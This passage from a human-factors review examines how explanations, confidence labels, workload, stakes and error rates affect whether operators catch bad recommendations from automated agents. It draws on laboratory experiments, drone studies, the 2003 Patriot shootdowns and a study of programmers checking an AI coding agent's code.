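More detail made no overall difference to how often people correctly rejected bad recommendations. With the more reliable Recommender, they rejected 67 percent of bad recommendations with less detail and 65 percent with more.

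Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as right only if the participant had also judged the information correctly. Some of the gain in right acceptances may therefore come from people who would have accepted the same recommendations anyway but now understood them better. That understanding is still useful, because an operator who knows why a plan is sound can more easily notice when it stops being sound.

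More detail also protected people from undue distrust. Participants given less detail accepted fewer correct recommendations if their Recommender was often inaccurate. Its reliability made no significant difference for those given more detail, presumably because they could check each recommendation on its merits.

Among people with the more detailed display, those with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76 percent of its bad recommendations, compared with 65 percent for those with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less closely at the explanations of an agent that was usually right, which fits the attention view. The 65 percent is a rough figure, because each person saw at most twelve bad recommendations from the more reliable Recommender. The experiment did not establish that the effect of reliability differed between the two displays.

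### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice rejected

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students do 100 missions with little detail and 100 with a lot. The Recommender was right on 75 of each hundred missions, and participants had 25 seconds to decide. The last row of the table is calculated with the same signal detection formulas as for the convoy. It shows what participants would have done with a lot of detail if they had been no more inclined to accept recommendations than they were with little.

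| | Good ones accepted (of 75) | Bad ones rejected (of 25) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little detail | 64.5 (86%) | 18.0 (72%) | 82.5 |
| More detail | 68.3 (91%) | 18.3 (73%) | 86.5 |
| More detail, same acceptance tendency as before | 66.7 (89%) | 19.2 (77%) | 85.9 |

With more detail, participants accepted almost four more good recommendations per hundred missions. They accepted about seven bad ones with or without the extra detail. The explanations had almost no effect on complacency as Wright and colleagues measured it.

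The explanations made participants better at telling good recommendations from bad, but also more willing to accept recommendations overall. For bad recommendations, the two changes canceled out, so participants did not accept more of them. If they had only become more willing to accept advice, they would have accepted more bad recommendations too.

It was reasonable here for participants to become readier to accept recommendations. If they had not, they would have caught about one more bad recommendation per hundred missions but rejected one or two more good ones, which is slightly worse overall if both mistakes do equal harm. It would be better overall if a wrong acceptance did more than roughly 1.7 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, as it might when the agent recommends firing a weapon. A designer who adds explanations to such a system cannot assume that operators will adjust how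 readily they accept recommendations to match the stakes.

Participants had also chosen the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time in twenty practice missions without the Recommender. They did no better with the Recommender's advice when it gave little detail, even though they had more practice by then. Advice they could not easily check seems to have helped little when people could do the task themselves.

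### Telling operators how confident the agent is

About half the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw how confident the Recommender was. "Highly confident" meant it was right 90 percent of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. An operator could use this to decide which recommendations to examine closely.

Participants paid attention to the confidence label. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74 percent of its bad recommendations, compared with 64 percent when it was highly confident. They also accepted fewer of the good ones, 87 percent instead of 91, and took longer to decide. They told good recommendations from bad ones about equally well in both cases. Over all the missions, people who saw the label made the right decision about 85 percent of the time, which was no real difference from the roughly 84 percent for people who did not see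 it. The label also did not make the detailed explanations more useful.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the system was in each case accepted bad advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which was a good policy on average.

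The override rule explains why one label was so much more useful than the other. If both mistakes are equally harmful, an operator without other evidence should accept advice that is right 60 percent of the time and reject advice that is right 25 percent of the time. Participants in the icing study could therefore decide from the label alone, whereas those who saw "somewhat confident" only had reason to look harder and still had to find the mistake.

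### Letting operators choose how much detail to see

People may read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Each student did 150 missions with a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. Students had little detail on 50 missions, more detail on another 50, and could choose the level of detail on the other 50.

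In the first experiment, participants looked at each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing whether to see extra detail. In the second, they started with little detail and could get more with one click. The extra detail appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen, yet participants chose it on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. Thirty-three of the 161 students never asked for it, and sixteen always did.

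Operators who could choose how much detail to see had some sense of when they needed more. In the first experiment, missions on which they asked for more detail had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But their decisions were no more accurate than when they always had either amount of detail. Their workload was also higher in the first experiment, perhaps because choosing took effort.

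Participants may have asked for detail too rarely. Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude this because participants asked for it mostly on hard missions, where they would make more mistakes anyway. A simple comparison of missions with and without the detail would therefore understate its usefulness. To measure that usefulness, researchers would have to give or withhold the detail at random when participants asked for it.

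Even when participants had no choice, more detail helped them less than in the laboratory's earlier work. In the first experiment, correct acceptances rose from 88 to 92 percent with more detail, but correct rejections did not improve and were on average highest with little detail. Explanations may take practice to use. In the first fifty missions of the second experiment, people with more detail were no better at telling good recommendations from bad than people with little, but in the last fifty they were clearly better.

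Because these results were weaker than earlier ones, the researchers pooled all six of their experiments that had compared little detail with more, including these two. They gave more weight to the experiments with more precise results. On average, more detail had these effects:

| Measure | Effect of more detail |
|---|---|
| Right acceptances | Higher |
| Right rejections | No clear change |
| Discrimination | Better |
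| Tendency to agree with the agent | Stronger |
| Time for a correct decision | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and perceived usability | Higher |

Across the six pooled experiments, explanations did not noticeably help operators reject the agent's wrong recommendations. This is the best available evidence on the question, but all six experiments used the same or a very similar task. The pooled result is therefore stable for this display but is little evidence about other kinds of explanation.

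### Deadlines, other tasks and higher stakes

If operators accept bad recommendations because they have too little attention to check them, an explanation should help most when it saves them work. Two earlier experiments from the same laboratory tested explanations under pressure. Participants had another task to do at the same time in Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft's experiment, and less time to decide in Tatasciore and Loft's.

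In both, more detail helped people tell good recommendations from bad, again mainly by leading them to accept more good ones. But the deadline or the extra task still hurt operators' performance about as much as it would have without the explanation. A designer should therefore not count on explanations to make up for an excessive workload.

Higher stakes may do more than extra detail to help operators reject bad recommendations. In an experiment by Loft and colleagues, participants knew they would lose more of their bonus for a mistake on a high-risk mission. They checked the advice more on those missions, as the rule for when to check predicts, and rejected more of the bad recommendations.

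The effect did not appear again in 2025. In the first experiment on self-chosen detail, participants faced the same kind of penalty but asked for more detail on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their decisions were no more accurate on the high-risk missions. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that participants failed to notice the risk, because the method had worked before. Small sums of money may still be an unreliable substitute for the real consequences of sending a vehicle to the wrong place.

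### Drones that explained their own mistakes

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, report that explanations made automation bias worse. Participants watched recorded missions of about ninety seconds in which several drones searched an area and explained their actions. For example, a drone might report mist and say that it was flying lower and slower to see better. Seventy-eight online workers watched one video each, and seven experts, including drone pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five.

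In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experts accepted that there was a person. The online workers who saw this video correctly answered an average of 23 percent of the questions about what was happening, compared with 62.5 percent for those who saw a drone correctly report mist.

The study shows that people, including experts, often believe a drone that explains a mistaken decision. But every video included some explanation, so the study does not show that the explanation was to blame, or whether the experts would have done better if they had seen the same mistake without one. The two videos also differed in what the drones reported, and verifying a person is a different task from verifying mist.

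The online workers' comments suggest another cause, a lack of usable information more than a lack of effort. Fifteen of them complained of trouble recognizing objects in the drones' video, and ten of those had watched the drone that followed the wrong object. About four fifths of the workers who watched that drone said they had looked at its camera feed or wanted to. Many of them apparently tried to check but could not see clearly enough to tell.

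The study offers better evidence about how detailed explanations should be. In two of the videos, one drone reported mist that did not exist while another correctly detected a person. Of the viewers given brief explanations, 64 percent understood both drones' reports and actions, compared with 48 percent of those given detailed ones. Only about a fifth of viewers said they had watched both drones' camera feeds, and one expert had time to read about just one of the drones. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because an operator reading one drone's long explanation is not watching the others.

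### How the reviews can be favorable

Van de Merwe and colleagues found seventeen experiments on transparency, published between 2000 and the start of 2021, that met their criteria. In six of them, people responded to an agent's proposals, as RoboLeader's operators do. In the other eleven, people either supervised a machine and sometimes took over, or only watched it.

Three of the experiments with proposals found that transparency led people to accept more good proposals and reject more bad ones, and one found no effect. None of the six found that transparency increased workload. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation.

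Much of this is more consistent with the Australian results than it seems. Good recommendations usually outnumber bad ones, so overall accuracy can rise when people accept more good recommendations but catch no more bad ones. Accuracy rose this way in the 2024 experiment. A review that reports better decisions therefore does not show whether people catch more errors.

Reviewers can also disagree about a single experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues say a study that used the Recommender showed that transparency improves decisions. This appears to be a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, but Tatasciore and colleagues report that more transparency in that experiment led participants to reject fewer of the bad recommendations and made them worse at telling good from bad. If so, only two of the experiments in the review clearly support the claim that explanations help people reject bad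 proposals.

Another of the six hints at how an explanation could do harm. Airline pilots, acting as ground staff, used an automated planner to find alternative landing sites for aircraft. They verified its plans less when it was more transparent. The display may have given them enough information that they needed fewer checks, or the explanation may have reassured them too much.

Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results into one estimate because some studies reported too few statistics. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and in twelve of the seventeen, the participants had no expertise in the task.

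### When an explanation exposes the error

An explanation can help an operator catch an error only if the error shows in it. RoboLeader's explanation, "dense fog", was enough for an operator who remembered the message from command. When the drone followed the wrong object, its explanation that it had detected a person only repeated the mistake, and the operator had to work out from a poor video image what the object was.

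The Recommender's detailed display falls between the two. It shows a missing storm or a wrong number, but not whether the mistake matters. On about a tenth of the missions with a good recommendation, the researchers included an error too small to change the answer, so that participants would not reject a plan as soon as they spotted any flaw. To reject a recommendation correctly, participants had to find the error, correct it and work out whether the other vehicle was now better, whereas they could often accept one after seeing that everything matched. This difference in effort may be why the display helped people accept good recommendations but did little to help them reject bad ones.

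The time and effort needed for checking also depend on the form of the explanation. Gegoff and colleagues think people decided faster with their detailed display because it used symbols and graphs, whereas most earlier studies had used text. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put still images from the camera into the drone's explanation so that the operator could check its claim against the evidence without looking elsewhere on the screen. A few participants mentioned using these images, but the study did not test whether the images helped operators catch more errors.

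Extra information can also leave the operator with a new question, as the age of RoboLeader's report seems to have done. Statements of uncertainty can do the same. If an agent reports that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed is unknown, the operator learns that the plan might be wrong, but not whether it is or how to find out. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, people understood an autonomous robot's situation better when they saw its reasons and expected outcomes. The improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

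For the convoy, a better explanation might show RoboLeader's reason next to command's latest message about the same stretch of road, so the operator could see the contradiction without relying on memory. But software that can find the contradicting message could often use it to correct the recommendation before the operator sees it. The remaining errors would be those that only the operator can recognize, because they depend on information the agent lacks or cannot interpret. For those, the agent can show what it assumed, but the operator still has to notice that the assumption is false.

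## Do the findings hold for trained operators and newer AI agents?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other newcomers. They typically worked for a few hours at most, with an agent that researchers had programmed to be wrong about a fifth to a third of the time. Professional operators have years of practice, and the agents they work with may make far fewer mistakes. Practice should help operators recognize bad recommendations, but after a long run of good ones they may be less prepared to look for mistakes.

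### Experienced drone operators

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested military operators in a simulated control room. In one set of trials, five reserve soldiers with four to seven years' experience watched drones for technical faults. With a paper checklist, they took about five minutes to check one aircraft, and they found monitoring five exhausting. The researchers then labeled each reading as intact, warning or fault and showed all the aircraft at once. Checking time fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within seconds, even with ten aircraft. When each aircraft appeared as a single icon on a map, they could monitor 15 to 17.

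When operators also had graphs of how each reading had changed over time, they nearly always found the source of a fault in under five minutes, compared with an earlier average of thirteen. But they gave more of their attention to each fault, so the number of aircraft they could supervise fell to ten.

Controlling drones was much harder than watching for faults. Ten operators each had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end. In later trials, tools that automated some of the camera work helped operators handle three drones alone. With four drones, some operators ignored one of the video feeds.

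Experience evidently does not remove the limits on attention. The numbers are rough because each condition had three to ten people. The same five soldiers did all the fault-watching trials, so practice may explain some of their improvement. The trials also measured how well operators noticed faults and events, not whether they accepted bad recommendations. However, five of the seven experts did accept a bad recommendation when a drone gave the explanation that it had found a person.

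### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

One case from the field is the US Army's Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, as at step 5 on the scale of automation. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as at step 6. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

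The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what the Patriot crew saw before the first shootdown. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no answer came. The crew fired. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit display did not show.

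*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without a further step. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the expected location and hit the F/A-18 instead.

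A news report in the AI Incident Database summarizes a different account from US Central Command, in which the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The difference matters for assigning blame because, if Hawley is right, no aircraft produced the track the operators saw. Even perfect knowledge of how friendly jets fly would not have helped them recognize that track as a friendly jet.

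### How far complacency explains the shootdowns

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the Patriot shootdowns at the request of an Army general worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation." In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which he traces to decisions others had made years before. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army drilled crews in routines more than in judgment and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

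Missing information explains much of the Tornado case. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second identification query that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The unanswered query seemed to confirm what the screen showed.

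The override rule also favored firing, because the crew could have died if they had rejected Patriot's classification and the missile had been real. But the rule depends on how often the system is wrong, which their training had left out. According to the Ministry of Defence, instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had no obvious reason to expect that.

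Complacency in the strict sense is harder to establish, because the inquiry does not describe a check that the crew skipped but could easily have made. Inferring complacency from the shootdown alone would be the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized.

The F/A-18 case fits the distance view better, at least on Hawley's account. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would fire on their own once their launchers were ready, and was not acting on a recommendation to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and also blames an automatic mode that gave operators few chances to influence what the system did.

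*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on how the military buys systems and develops their software. This is compatible with much of Hawley's account, since the failure to fix known classification errors came long before any operator had to judge one.

Teaching operators to be skeptical does not fully solve the problem either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, whose crews learn to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the paper, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. *Machine Failing* also lists this shootdown as a case of flawed development, so how much blame belongs to the crew and how much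 to the machine is in dispute.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense department, recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. Hawley doubts that more control is enough, because people are poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then understanding the overall situation again within seconds. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. In later tests, operators still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

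### One commander and a hundred robots

OFFSET, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, tested much larger robot teams outdoors at military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker report that one person commanded 100 robots and completed the missions.

The contrast with the three-drone limit is partly explained by the difference between the two jobs. The drone operators had to follow separate video feeds. The swarm commander, according to Oregon State University, chose a "play" for the robots to carry out and could make small adjustments, much as a quarterback does. Because one command could set many robots moving, the commander's work did not have to grow in proportion to the number of robots.

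Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors, and the researchers estimated overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that this lasted only a few minutes at a time. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) examined how often and how long vehicles were blocked. Another team's *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an exercise that tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

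None of these measures counts how often people accept bad recommendations, and a commander who chooses plays has a more active role than one who approves an agent's choices. A swarm can also be large enough to complete its mission despite bad decisions. If the attention view is right, a few minutes of overload are enough for a commander to accept a bad recommendation. Researchers could test this by having an agent make deliberate mistakes during periods of overload and at other times.

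### Overseeing an AI coding agent

Researchers wrote RoboLeader's explanations in advance. A mediator built on a language model could explain any plan fluently and make mistakes that nobody had scripted. Programmers already supervise AI agents that plan and carry out work from a short request, so their experience gives some idea of what operators may face.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible failure in two, and had a silent defect in two. The visible failures made automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem, while the silent defects passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and change anything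 before handing the work over.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each participant got in checking.

| What happened | Silent defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
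| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would immediately show a total other than zero. Most participants who missed defects made some effort to check, but they did not work out what could be wrong and test for it. The five who overlooked their own evidence resemble the people in Berlin who looked up the right readings without taking them in.

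Programming skill seems to have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For robot teams, this suggests training operators to plan routes and assess hazards themselves, not just to use the agent.

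A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. In Berlin, one early wrong diagnosis seemed to protect people even after as many as twenty correct ones. The early and later failures there were of the same kind, and participants had a narrower set of readings to check.

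The tendency to make general checks is likely to carry over to robots. If software confirms that a planned route avoids every known obstacle, an operator might take this as proof that the plan is good, even if it sends the robots to the wrong building. High confidence would be no more reliable there than in programming.

Participants left 61 percent of silent defects unfixed, but that figure is a poor forecast for robot teams. A programmer can run code many times before anyone uses it, while an operator may have only one chance to approve a route, based on messages that arrived earlier. But the convoy operator had to check only one hazard, rather than find an unknown flaw anywhere in a program. The study also measured successful oversight only on defects, so the missed defects could reflect either difficulty telling good code from bad or a general tendency to accept the agent's work.

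### When errors become rare

Participants in the programming study saw faulty code in four of six tasks. An agent that operators would want to use every day should be wrong far less often. The override rule implies that a sensible operator will then catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even without becoming careless.

Suppose an operator's discrimination is 1.5, close to that of the convoy operators who got no reasons, and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. In signal detection terms, the best cut-off for accepting a recommendation, measured from halfway between the average good and the average bad recommendation, is

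cut-off = −ln(*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)) ÷ discrimination

where *r* is again the agent's reliability and ln is the natural logarithm. If the agent is right two thirds of the time, the cut-off is −0.46. The average bad recommendation is at −0.75, just below the cut-off, and about 39 percent of bad recommendations seem sound enough to accept. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time, the cut-off drops to −1.96, and the operator accepts about 89 percent of the bad ones.

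| Out of 1,000 recommendations, the agent gets wrong | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (1 in 3) | 129 | 75 | 204 |
| 50 (1 in 20) | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| 10 (1 in 100) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The operator catches 61 percent of the errors when they are common and about 1 percent when only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. Total mistakes still fall from 204 to 10 because there are so few errors to miss. Compared with accepting every recommendation, careful judgment prevents 129 mistakes in the first case, two or three in the second and almost none in the third.

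Real operators may do worse than this if rare errors also lead them to check less or leave them out of practice. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. People caught a smaller share of the bad recommendations when the Recommender was more accurate, but in Berlin a longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. In the 1993 flight simulations, constant reliability led to poor monitoring even when reliability was low, so rare errors are not the only cause.

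Total harm can rise even when supervisors accept fewer wrong recommendations. If the agent's error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 100, the number of wrong recommendations they accept falls to a little under a quarter of what it was. Total harm still rises if each remaining error does five times as much damage, perhaps because developers have fixed the simple ones, or if people use the agent for five times as many decisions.

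High stakes should make operators more cautious, but when errors are rare, caution leads them to reject many good recommendations. Suppose the agent is wrong once in a hundred times and a wrong acceptance does 99 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The best cut-off is then halfway between good and bad. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator would catch about eight of the ten bad ones but also reject about 224 good ones, which few organizations would tolerate for long. To catch more errors without rejecting so many good recommendations, operators need to get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which takes clearer evidence or more skill.

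The error rate also depends on what errors are counted against. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 2003 campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also destroyed two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Hawley points out that these were two of the eleven targets that US Patriot units engaged, or 18 percent. For an operator deciding whether to fire, the relevant figure is how often the system is wrong when it reports a threat.

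That figure may have been much higher than 18 percent. The television station CBS-11 reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If so, either the software or the crews must have screened out nearly all of them, because there were so few engagements. The number that crews caught themselves would be better evidence of how carefully they checked than the two shootdowns alone.
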